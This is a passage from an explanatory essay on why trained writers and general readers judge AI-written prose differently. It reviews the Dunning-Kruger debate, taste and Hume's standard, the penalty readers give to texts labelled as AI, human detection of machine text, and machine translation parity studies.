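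Real ratings also contain noise. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of the errors are smaller than 2 points. The skilled rater would then choose A about 25% of the time, and the unskilled rater about 71%. If 25 such unskilled raters voted, A would win about 99% of the time.

Random error alone couldn't produce a preference for A, because adding noise to the skilled rater's scores would pull the choices towards 50% but never past it.

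The general readers chose the prompted AI text over the MFA writers' excerpts 57% of the time, a much weaker preference than the 71% in the example. Either the weight they gave to substance was closer to the switching point, or that weight differed quite a lot between readers.

A low *w* could come from a lack of skill or from a taste for easy reading, and the ratings would be the same. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask readers something other than which text they prefer. They could ask whether a paragraph contradicts itself, since missing a contradiction shows a lack of skill whatever the reader's taste. Dunning cites earlier research in which readers often claimed to understand a passage deeply without noticing direct contradictions in it.

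### The statistical objections

Most criticism of Kruger and Dunning concerns how people rate themselves. Suppose that everyone, whatever their skill, guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average 12.5, would overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, who average 87.5, would underestimate by 22.5. This would look much like Kruger and Dunning's 1999 results, although nobody has more self-knowledge than anyone else. *Debunking the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2023) includes this better-than-average effect among its objections.

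Percentiles also make the errors look worse than raw scores do. In the 1999 logic study, the weakest and strongest students all thought they had got about 14 questions right. Fortune (2023) reports that the weakest overestimated their scores by around 20 percentage points and the strongest underestimated theirs by roughly 15. On the percentile scale, the weakest students' error was nearly 50 points.

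Another objection is regression to the mean. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest-scoring group includes some people who scored below their actual ability. Even if they judge their ability fairly, their self-estimates will seem too high compared with their scores. Clearer Thinking explains that a test's minimum score can have a similar effect, because people near the bottom can overestimate their score but have little room to underestimate it.

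Dunning replies that the weakest students also overestimate how many answers they got right, which involves no comparison with others. He also says that correcting for unreliable tests changes the results very little. UCLA Anderson Review reports a study in which chess players, including the weakest, overrated themselves even though they knew their official ratings.

The largest test, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), models mathematically how people might estimate their own scores. In the model, people start with a belief about their ability, then adjust it according to which answers they think they got right. They have a probability ε of misjudging whether each answer was right. If ε is the same for everyone, an optimistic starting belief is enough to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern. In a second version, ε is higher for people with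 low scores, as Kruger and Dunning's theory requires.

Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each, and the second version of the model fitted both sets of answers better. The statistical evidence was strong, but the difference was modest. In grammar, the best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. Letting ε vary reduced the model's total squared error by only about 1%.

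The objections therefore weaken the most famous claim, that unskilled people overestimate themselves enormously. Much of that overestimation would appear even if people were merely optimistic and not very well informed. The finding about marking other people's tests holds up better. The better-than-average effect concerns people's opinions of themselves, so it doesn't explain why they would misjudge a stranger's grammar. Regression to the mean would have made the gap between the markers smaller, because any good grammarians put in the bottom group by bad luck would have marked well when they came back. But the finding depends on far fewer people than the research on self-assessment, since Jansen and colleagues didn't repeat the marking.

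### How much the two skills overlap

In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues question the explanation itself. They asked people to solve visual reasoning puzzles and judge their own answers. Weak performers had less information about whether they were right, but they used what they had as efficiently as strong performers did. McIntosh and colleagues took this to refute the idea that unskilled people have a separate failure of self-insight.

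In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning responded to a study of this type. He said that high performers were better judges before the researchers separated the two abilities statistically, and that the abilities are not separated in real life. This is the more useful point for someone hiring raters, because a rater's failure to notice an empty paragraph matters even if the cause is that they know too little about writing.

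Dunning also told Nautilus that the effect is most worrying where doing a task and judging it overlap. The two are practically the same in logic, but in golf Dunning, who calls himself a horrible player, can judge his shots by where the ball lands. Writing must be somewhere in between. Some editors can recognise a good story without being able to write one, and many people who have never tried to write fiction read it closely. Raters may mostly need practice in noticing how prose works, which writers get from revising their own. But bad judges of prose rarely get feedback as clear as a golfer's.

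Teachers are a possible counter-example. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of LLMs in education, reports that experienced teachers were more likely to give high scores to high-quality LLM texts. This seems to conflict with the idea that experience makes people better at recognising when polished writing is weak. But the texts may have been good by the standards of a school essay, where clear structure and correct grammar rightly earn marks. A teacher who has spent years rewarding those qualities is skilled at judging school essays, but may judge short stories no better than a general reader does.

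## Second explanation: readers want different things from a text

General readers who choose the smoother of two stories may be as sensible as a teacher who rewards a clear essay. Fiction has no marking scheme, and someone reading on a train after work may want a story that is easy to follow and whose mood is clear. Having to read a sentence twice makes the story worse for that reader.

On this explanation, skilled raters may well notice more, but that doesn't make their choice right for everybody. A novelist who has read "at the heart of the community" hundreds of times finds it tedious, while someone who meets it twice a year can still find it moving. The novelist's boredom depends on past reading as much as on the phrase. Unlike people reading for pleasure, editors also have a professional reason to value originality, because they have to find the manuscript that stands out.

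It should be possible to tell a lack of skill from a difference of taste once readers have understood both texts. Readers who lacked skill should change their minds when they see what they missed, while those who wanted something else from a text should keep their choice.

### Poems that were easier to understand

Much of the argument about taste goes back to a poetry experiment that Porter and Machery (2024) reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose ten poets, ranging from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. For each poet, they took five of the less popular poems and the first five poems GPT-3.5 produced when asked to write in the same style. GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date, so the results don't show how good AI poetry is today.

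In the first experiment, 1,634 people each saw one poet's five poems mixed with the five imitations and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 other people rated ten of the poems for 14 qualities on seven-point scales. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. The gap was widest for rhythm. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems had no clear lead.

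Porter and Machery think that people liked the AI poems because the poems were straightforward. The Plath imitation was plainly about sadness and the Whitman imitation about the beauty of nature. One of the human-written poems was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which satirizes the readers of a now-defunct newspaper and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. Non-experts may not have the time or interest to work out a poem like that.

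The reasons people gave for their guesses complicate this explanation. They wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" about human poems 144 times and about AI poems 29 times. Someone who follows Eliot's satire but would still rather read about sadness has a different taste, but these comments suggest that many people missed something in the poems.

*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) examines all 50 imitations. One is a copy of the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Among the other 49 poems, 42 use four-line stanzas, and nearly all have the same few rhyme schemes. Davis gives a simple rule that classifies a poem as AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule classifies about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis also found almost no original thoughts in the imitations and some nonsense, such as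 a narrator who watches a bird "and felt the world amass".

Davis considers a real Whitman poem better than its imitation, almost as a matter of objective fact, but thinks that readers' preference for the cheery, shallow imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". Most of the ten poets are difficult, and Davis suspects that readers would have liked Longfellow, Kipling or Frost more. If so, the readers wanted accessible verse and didn't much mind whether a human or an LLM wrote it.

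Porter and Machery also asked the people in the first experiment how often they read poetry, how much they liked it and whether they had ever taken a course in it. None of these was linked to measurably better guesses. If skill rose steadily with experience, the keener readers should have done at least a little better, so the result is weak evidence against a simple skill gradient. It is weak because guessing who wrote a poem is a different task from judging how good it is, and because nine in ten of these people read poetry a few times a year at most, which left few experienced readers for comparison.

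### Short stories since 2025

More recent tests with fiction have found a similar preference. For *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, the psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave each reader one short story by a person or an AI. They told half the readers that a person wrote it and the other half that ChatGPT did, regardless of who actually wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were.

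The same people gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human, so they must have liked something in the AI texts themselves rather than the idea of machine writing. Weisberg told reporters that the AI stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human ones left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. The psychologist Cameron Jones, who wasn't involved in the study, suggested to Il Foglio that models learn to write like an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to nearly everyone.

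This fits a preference for plain meaning, but the design can't confirm it. Each person read only one story, so nobody chose a plain story over a subtle one. A comprehension question would have helped to distinguish that preference from a failure to follow the story.

In two further studies, about 900 people read both kinds of story and guessed who wrote each one. They were right 39% of the time in one study and 52% in the other. People who said they knew about AI did better, but those who said they knew about literature didn't. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people slightly preferred two stories by ChatGPT-4o to one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. Their reading habits made no significant difference, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have shown up.

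If people gain most of the skill by revising their own sentences, those who differ only in how many novels they read may not differ much in judgement.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a test with readers who were keener than most. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) reports that visitors to his blog rated eight very short stories about a demon and guessed who wrote each one. ChatGPT wrote four, and Lawrence and three other established fantasy novelists, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, wrote the rest. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories also had the higher average. In Lawrence's first round, two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

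About 3,000 people voted on who wrote the first story, and 1,129 rated the last. The often-repeated figure of 964 readers comes from *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, an article on a pro-AI blog, and isn't in Lawrence's post. One of the other novelists also took the test, got four out of five guesses wrong, and named two AI stories as the best. One person's choices prove little, but these are the opposite of what we would expect from the skill explanation.

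The human stories may not have been very good. Lawrence points out that the four novelists write long series and that stories of about 350 words are not their strength. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction*, a reply to the test, argues that Hobb's story depends on the demon being a surprise, which doesn't work for anyone who has just read seven other stories about demons. If the AI stories were better, the readers' preference needs no special explanation. The readers also guessed the authors while rating, so their guesses could have affected their scores, and many gave up before the end.

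### A profile for each reader

All these tests report averages, which can't show what individual readers care about. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to find this out through a six-step reanalysis of five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 raters.

1. Software measures 17 features of each text. These include sentence length, range of vocabulary, the number of kinds of rhetorical device, how positive the mood is, and how much sentence length varies, which the researchers call rhythm.
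2. The researchers add up each rater's marks for a text and rescale the totals, so that the rater's least favourite text gets 0 and the favourite gets 1. If a rater's totals run from 10 to 30, a total of 20 becomes 0.5. This puts harsh and generous raters on the same scale.
3. They pair up the texts that each rater scored and drop the ties. For each remaining pair, they record which text the rater preferred and how the two differ on the 17 features.
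4. They train a separate random forest for each rater to predict the preferred text from those differences. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and then votes.
5. They calculate how much each feature helped the forest to sort the pairs. The resulting 17 numbers are the rater's profile.
6. A clustering program divides the profiles into two groups of similar ones, without any information about who the raters were.

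This resembles the weighted sum of polish and substance, with 17 weights instead of two, although a random forest can also pick up combinations of features.

The two groups largely matched the raters' backgrounds. The group that Marco and colleagues call "surface-focused" consisted mainly of crowd workers and business students, whose choices depended most on readability, vocabulary, and the length and grammatical complexity of sentences. The "holistic" group consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, for whom range of themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered most. Creative writing students were spread across both groups.

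The AI texts that the business students often preferred used easier words than the human ones but had longer and more deeply nested sentences, so the surface-focused raters didn't simply want short sentences. Marco and colleagues conclude that the idea of a universal standard for good writing may be an oversimplification.

The trouble is that no dataset had both general readers and experts. Marco and colleagues give the share of choices that went to AI text in four of them:

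| Texts | Raters | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words, half by ordinary writers and half by a small model | 68 business students | 58% |
| 65 comic stories from one prompt, 60 of them by 12 models | 10 creative writing students | 23% |
| 180 film synopses of about 600 words, by GPT-4 or the novelist Patricio Pron | 6 scholars, editors and teachers | 13% |
| 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by models | 7 professional writers, teachers and literary agents | 2% |

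AI's share falls as the raters become more expert, but almost everything else about the comparisons changes too. The business students compared writing by a small model with writing by ordinary people, while the last group compared writing by older chatbots with writing from *The New Yorker*. Business students might have preferred *The New Yorker* as well. The 23% is also hard to interpret because it combines results for GPT-4 and 11 other models. The creative writing students rated GPT-4 above the human writers for most qualities.

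The profiles have the same weakness, because a feature can help predict a rater's choices only if the texts differ in it. The *New Yorker* stories each used about ten kinds of rhetorical device. The short synopses used fewer than two when a person wrote them and fewer than one when the model did, so the business students had little chance to show that they cared about rhetoric.

The experts' profiles are also hard to interpret, because the experts nearly always preferred the human text. Any feature that separates human from AI text will therefore predict their choices, whether or not the experts care about it. For example, GPT-4's synopses were far more cheerful than Pron's, so a critic who chose Pron for his plots would seem to dislike cheerfulness. Marco and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes and suggest experiments that change one feature and hold the others constant.

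Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and general readers to judge the same pairs, and the two groups still differed, so the difference doesn't depend on these profiles. The profiles offer a plausible guess about what each kind of reader values.

### Whether general readers have stable preferences

General readers in the MFA experiment barely agreed with one another (kappas of 0.08 to 0.26). If they all wanted easy texts with an obvious mood, they should have agreed more, so a single shared taste can't be the whole explanation. They could still have firm tastes that differ from person to person.

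Suppose that 57 out of 100 readers always prefer the AI text and the other 43 always prefer the human one. Two readers picked at random will agree 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²), which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 even though every reader is consistent. Now suppose instead that none of the 100 has a settled taste, and each picks the AI text with a probability of 57%. Agreement is still 51% and kappa is still 0.

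Asking everyone the same questions twice would separate these cases. Porter and Machery, Sears and Weisberg and Lawrence collected only one judgement of each text from each reader, so we can't tell from their results which case is closer to the truth.

The random forests' predictions may not be evidence of the raters' tastes. Marco and colleagues tested the forests on pairs that they had kept out of the training, but the texts in those pairs could have appeared in other pairs that the forests did train on. If a rater scored ten stories completely at random, a forest trained on 36 of the 45 possible pairs could still learn roughly where each story falls in the rater's order. It could then predict many of the other nine pairs, which would make the rater appear to have a taste.

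The poetry experiment gives better evidence of a shared preference, because each of the five AI poems had a higher average rating than any of the five human poems. Random answers from nearly 700 people wouldn't produce that pattern. General readers may share a preference when one text is much harder to read than the other, as Eliot's poems are harder than GPT-3.5's, but have only weak preferences between two literary passages of similar difficulty. Even a stable preference could come from a lack of skill, though, as it does for the rater who always gives substance too little weight.

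### Hume's good judges

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the philosopher David Hume tried to show how tastes can differ while some judgements are still better than others. The essay begins with two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's taste can be wrong. The other is that some opinions about books are absurd. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

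Hume's solution relies on a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both think it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Although the pleasure of drinking the wine was in the tasters' minds, the leather and iron they tasted came from a real object in the barrel.

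Some judgements about a text can be checked against the text itself. Three people who commented on Lawrence's results noticed continuity errors in the seventh story, which ChatGPT wrote, and anyone can reread the story to confirm them. Nobody can confirm by rereading that an overcooked spaghetti noodle is a bad simile. The closest substitute is agreement among trained writers, who often objected to the same line without consulting each other.

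Hume thought a good judge has sound sense, notices small details, has practice, has compared many works and is free from prejudice. He took the shared verdict of such judges as the standard of taste. The MFA writers have practice and have compared many works, but at least one wanted to choose the human text, so they may not be free from prejudice.

General readers may mostly lack other poems to compare with. The repetitiveness that Davis describes is obvious to someone who reads 50 poems, but it can't be seen in a single one. A person may reasonably enjoy their first cheerful poem in rhyming four-line stanzas and be tired of the form by the tenth. Experience has then changed the person's taste, which makes it hard to say whether skill or taste explains the disagreement.

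Hume also thought that some differences in taste come from people's temperaments and the customs of their time and country, and that no one should try to correct these. A reader may love Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50 without being wrong at any age. A liking for easy stories could be one of these differences. If so, a general reader who enjoys the plainer story isn't making a mistake, but could still be wrong to call it better written. Participants in the MFA experiment had to judge which text was better written, but some general readers may have picked the one they enjoyed more.

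A common objection is that Hume's argument is circular, because we recognise good judges by the works they admire and good works by the judges who admire them. Hume replied that whether a person has practice or notices fine details is a question of fact, which people can investigate without first agreeing about books. That partly answers the objection, but good judges can still share a fashion. Hume's other example of an absurd opinion was that John Bunyan was as good as the essayist Joseph Addison, but many critics today would rank Bunyan higher. Hume's safeguard was time, because admiration that lasts through many generations and across countries is unlikely to be fashion, but no text by a language model is old enough for that test.

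### Where taste can settle the matter

Taste most convincingly explains disagreements about light fiction, birthday verses and bedtime stories, which exist to please their readers. If someone liked an AI story about a demon best, no further fact could show that they should have preferred another. Taste is a less convincing explanation for literary stories, because a reader can reasonably dislike a subtle ending, but a reader who missed its second meaning hasn't judged that meaning at all.

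Taste explains much less when a text has to be correct. Patients may prefer a warm, well-organised letter about their medicine to a curt one, but the warm letter is worse if it gives the wrong dose. If both letters give the right dose, the patient is probably the best judge of which is easier to follow. But most patients can't tell from the letter whether the dose is right.

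## Third explanation: skilled readers recognise machine text and mark it down

Skilled readers may give a passage a low score partly because they recognise that a machine wrote it. The two earlier explanations assume that they are responding to the prose itself. A novelist who reads that a hardware store "stood at the heart of the community" may think of ChatGPT at once and read the rest less generously. If asked to explain the low score, the novelist will find weaknesses to cite, because most passages have some. Those criticisms may all be accurate even if they aren't the reason for the score.

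If this explanation is right, some of what looks like discernment is prejudice. This can happen in a blind evaluation only if readers mark a text down when they believe a machine wrote it and can recognise machine text without a label.

### Changing the label and keeping the text

Researchers can measure the prejudice by giving everyone the same text and varying only the stated author. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 such experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Most people read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

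Raj and colleagues tried to remove the penalty. They used stories about aliens and robots, gave the AI a name and a face, and asked people to judge only coherence and objective quality. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty, although one of the 16 experiments found no clear penalty for a plain AI label. Their *Online Appendix* also describes a test with five prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably all written by people. The AI label made these less appealing too, so the penalty doesn't depend on weaknesses in machine prose.

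The penalty seems to come from a feeling that the text is less authentic. One reader in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found a text well written, but said after learning of the AI's involvement that "it lacked a soul, so I lowered my evaluation".

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller experiment, found no reliable penalty for an AI label. It analysed ratings from 254 people who each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 under a human name and 4.52 under Claude's. This 4% fall is close to the larger series' 6.2%, but with so few people it could easily be chance. The label may also affect opinions more than behaviour. In an experiment with 654 people, Martin Abel of Bowdoin College and a co-author found that an AI label lowered readers' assessments of a story, but not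 the time they spent reading it or what they would pay to finish it.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used pairwise comparisons, which makes their results easier to compare with the MFA experiment. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own versions, and asked 556 people which passage in each pair fitted the named style better. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without authorship labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

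So GPT-4 lost 7.5 percentage points when readers knew who wrote both passages. A trained writer who recognised every machine text in a blind evaluation would have the same knowledge. On the MFA experiment's style question, trained writers chose the prompted AI text 22 points less often than general readers did (29% against 51%), so even with perfect recognition, a 7.5-point bias would explain only about a third of that gap.

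Trained writers may be more prejudiced against AI than most people, though. Todasco and Cesare also asked people how positive they felt about AI. Their figures imply that the AI label lowered the average person's willingness to recommend a story by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and by about 1.1 points for someone one standard deviation less positive about AI. If professional writers tend to feel that way, their prejudice could be three times as strong as the average person's, which would be enough to explain the whole gap.

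*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether skill matters. In the study, 786 people rated short essays and stories, and about half were told how much help the writer had from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT had drafted an essay, disclosing this lowered ratings by 0.32 stars out of five among raters who were confident in their own writing, and by 0.23 among the less confident. For stories, disclosure lowered the confident raters' scores by 0.26 stars and had no clear effect on the others'. The prejudice explanation predicts this pattern, but the differences are small, and confident raters aren't necessarily skilled, since the weakest grammarians in Kruger and Dunning's study were confident too.

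### Reasons can follow the label

The MFA writers' detailed reasons suggest that they were judging the prose, though a label can change a judge's reasons as well as the choice. Haverals and Martin gave the same pairs to 13 language models and asked them to explain their choices, which shifted even more with the labels than people's did. In Mistral Medium 3's explanations, GPT-4's Cockney passage was "standard English with occasional slang" under the true labels and "more natural and less forced" when the labels were swapped. The people in the experiment didn't have to explain their choices, so we can't tell whether their reasons would have changed too.

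People did judge by the text rather than the label when a style had an exact rule. One exercise bans the letter *e*, but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose that version when it was labelled correctly, and only six of 33 did when the label credited it to a person. The numbers are small, but the human label clearly didn't make people more likely to choose it.

### Who can recognise machine text

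Most people are bad at recognising machine text when it isn't labelled. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people couldn't reliably distinguish news articles written by six models from articles written by people.

Some people are extremely good at recognising machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines, and had models write 150 more from the same headlines. Raters judged them in batches of 60 and never learned which answers were right. In the first batch, four people who didn't use LLMs for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used LLMs for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and 4% of the human ones.

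Those five then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, even though the researchers had tried to disguise the machine text in two batches. They paraphrased one batch, and for the other they gave the model a list of the signs that the raters looked for. Individual raters were less reliable, and one of the five caught none of the 30 articles written with the list. The models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

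The raters mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, especially "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three things. They also noticed flawless grammar, vaguely optimistic endings and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. One rater spotted that the articles reused the same few names for people, and nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

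### Familiarity or writing skill

The four people who guessed badly included a professional writer and a copywriter who was also an author, neither of whom used LLMs much, so practice in writing wasn't enough to guess well. Another of the four used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and didn't use them for writing. Most of the five good guessers were editors, proofreaders or writers who also used LLMs in their work.

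Russell and colleagues tested ten new recruits, and only four did well enough to join the study, though all ten had editing or writing experience and often used LLMs. The study's results therefore show what a few of the best people can do, and a typical editor may do much worse.

Other studies also suggest that expertise in a subject is a weak substitute for knowing how models write. Loth and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.35) between people's accuracy and the expertise they claimed. But *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which academic peer reviewers did no better than chance at telling whether a human or a model had written research abstracts. This matches Sears and Weisberg's short-story studies, in which accuracy improved with claimed knowledge of AI but not of literature.

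If recognising machine text depends on familiarity with LLMs, the prejudice explanation applies to only some skilled readers. A novelist who never uses a chatbot may dislike machine writing intensely and still fail to recognise it. People who know LLMs well can recognise it but may not mind it as much. When Li and colleagues revealed that ChatGPT had drafted a text, ratings fell mainly among raters who knew ChatGPT least. But for stories that ChatGPT had only edited, it was the raters who knew it well who gave lower ratings. Raj and colleagues found no consistent effect of familiarity.

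### Why confident readers seldom find out that they are wrong

Russell and colleagues' four poor guessers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the good guessers' 4.4 in the same batch. Ordinary reading does little to correct such confidence. Suppose someone reads 100 machine-written texts and recognises the 40 clumsiest. The other 60 pass as human, so the reader remembers 40 successes and no failures. The reader will also conclude that machine prose is clumsy, having mistaken the better examples for human writing. When the same reader wrongly suspects a human writer, that writer is rarely there to correct the mistake.

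A low opinion of a text can also lead readers to suspect that AI wrote it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content. Some had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. So even if skilled raters suspect the same texts they mark down, the suspicion may not have caused the low mark.

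### Faults and signs of origin

Some of the signs that Russell and colleagues' raters relied on are faults no matter who wrote the text. A vaguely hopeful ending wastes readers' time in human writing too. Quoted experts who all sound alike make an article worse, and they also suggest that a machine wrote it, because a model working only from a headline has to write the quotes without interviewing anyone.

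Other signs of machine text, such as the name Emily, have nothing to do with an article's quality. Flawless grammar is a merit, so a rater who marked a text down for it would be judging only its origin.

Stock phrases are harder to classify, because they can become faults through repetition, like the rhyming four-line stanzas in the poetry experiment. Calling a bridge "a testament to" its engineers is fine once, but someone who has read the phrase in 50 machine-written articles is tired of it. This isn't prejudice against machines if the reader dislikes the phrase just as much in a person's article. But the reader may also take the phrase as proof that a machine wrote the article, and mark down the rest of it. When Russell and colleagues' good guessers wrongly flagged a human article as machine-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used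 a word like "delve" or "crucial".

### An experiment that could separate them

Fine-tuning removed faults and signs of origin together, so a better experiment would vary the true author, the stated author and the cue independently.

Researchers would start with passages that people and models wrote from the same briefs. An editor would make two versions of each, one with a cue such as "a testament to" and one with a plain equivalent. Each version would be shown with a human name, a model's name or no name, which gives 12 combinations of source, wording and label (2 × 2 × 3). No rater would see the same passage twice.

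The raters would first take a test of skill, such as finding contradictions and empty sentences in human prose, and a separate test of recognising machine text. After rating each passage, they would also say who they thought wrote it, because people don't always remember labels. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of 300 couldn't correctly recall what they had been shown about the author.

If raters believe the human name, the cue can no longer persuade them that a machine wrote the passage, so any remaining penalty is for the cue itself. Suppose that the cue costs a passage 1 point when there is no name and 0.4 points under a human name. Then 0.4 points are for the phrase and 0.6 are for what it suggests about the author. The three possibilities predict different results:

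| What the cue is | Penalty under a believed human name | Raters who penalise it most |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in itself | Same as with no name | Those with the most writing skill |
| A fault through repetition | Same as with no name | Those who have read the most machine text |
| Only a sign of origin | Close to zero | Those who recognise machine text and dislike it |

The true author also has to vary, because the editor can only remove faults that someone has thought to list. If the models' passages still score lower without the cue and under a human name, they must be worse in some other way.

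Haverals and Martin varied the true and stated authors, and Li and colleagues asked about confidence, but neither team manipulated cues or measured skill. One obstacle is recruiting enough skilled readers. If each person reads one story, researchers need about 800 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.2 points in Todasco and Cesare's experiment. The MFA experiment had 28 trained writers. Having each writer rate many passages would reduce the number needed, but writers who kept seeing the names of people and models would soon guess what the experiment was about.

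## Texts with checkable errors: translation and medical writing

Unlike most fiction, translations and medical answers can contain errors that someone with the right knowledge can prove. Suppose a German hospital tells a patient to come for a blood test *nüchtern*. The word can mean "sober", but before a blood test it means "without having eaten". The translation "Please make sure you are sober when you arrive" is clear, polite English, but a patient who follows it may eat breakfast and spoil the test.

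An error in a translation or medical text is an error whatever the reader's taste. If general readers rate machine-written text highly only because their tastes differ from those of skilled raters, the two groups should still agree about which of two translations is more accurate, whereas if general readers lack skill, they should miss errors that skilled raters find.

In translation, skill includes knowing the original language. A skilled English writer who knows no German would see nothing wrong with "sober", and the smoothness of a translation is weak evidence of its accuracy. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, used software to score about 130,000 translated paragraphs from novels on how closely their grammar resembled that of text originally written in English and on how faithful they were to the source. The two scores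 were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.04).

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, presented in random order, from 0 to 100. Their scores did not differ significantly between the system's translations and human ones.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with five raters. Two were professional translators, and three were language technology researchers who knew both languages but had no qualification in translation. All five saw each Chinese sentence with the sentences around it and ranked three English versions: the human one, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. A statistical method called TrueSkill turned the rankings into scores.

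In the professionals' rankings, the human translation scored 2.2 and Microsoft's scored 1.2. In the non-experts' rankings, they scored 1.3 and 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130, though both figures are low.

These scores cover only sentences originally written in Chinese. The other half of Microsoft's test sentences were written in English and translated into Chinese, and the system then translated them back. Translated sentences tend to be simpler than original ones, which makes them easier for a machine to translate. On this half, the five raters together scored Microsoft's system slightly above the human translation, but the difference was not significant.

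The professionals didn't always favour the human translation. The human translator rendered one headline about a loft in downtown Los Angeles as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professionals ranked this below Microsoft's version, which at least mentioned the loft. One of the three non-experts thought the two were equally good.

With so few raters, the difference between the groups could reflect the particular people involved. It may also come partly from how well each rater knew English, since all three non-experts were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English.

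### Errors that raters couldn't see

Professional skill is little help when translators can't see enough of the text to judge it. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professional translators whether a human translation or Microsoft's machine translation was more faithful to the Chinese original. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When they saw whole news articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

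Readers can catch some translation errors in a whole article that they would miss in a single sentence. In one article, Microsoft's system translated the name of a Hong Kong event as the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, in the next sentence, as the "Python Cultural Festival". Someone who read only the second sentence in English would have no reason to suspect an error.

Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second human translation, which the supplier edited heavily to make the English sound natural. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences from each version without knowing where they came from. Some of the meaning was missing from 62 sentences of the heavily edited translation, 34 of the machine translation and 22 of the first human translation.

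The editing had removed some of the content, which nobody could see without the Chinese original. Professionals who could read the Chinese noticed the loss. Comparing whole articles, they judged the first human translation more accurate 64% of the time and the edited one 27%. Native English revisers who saw only the English leaned towards the edited version for fluency (44% to 34%), although that difference could be chance. People had written both translations, so dislike of machine authorship can't explain the professionals' choice.

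### Marking every error

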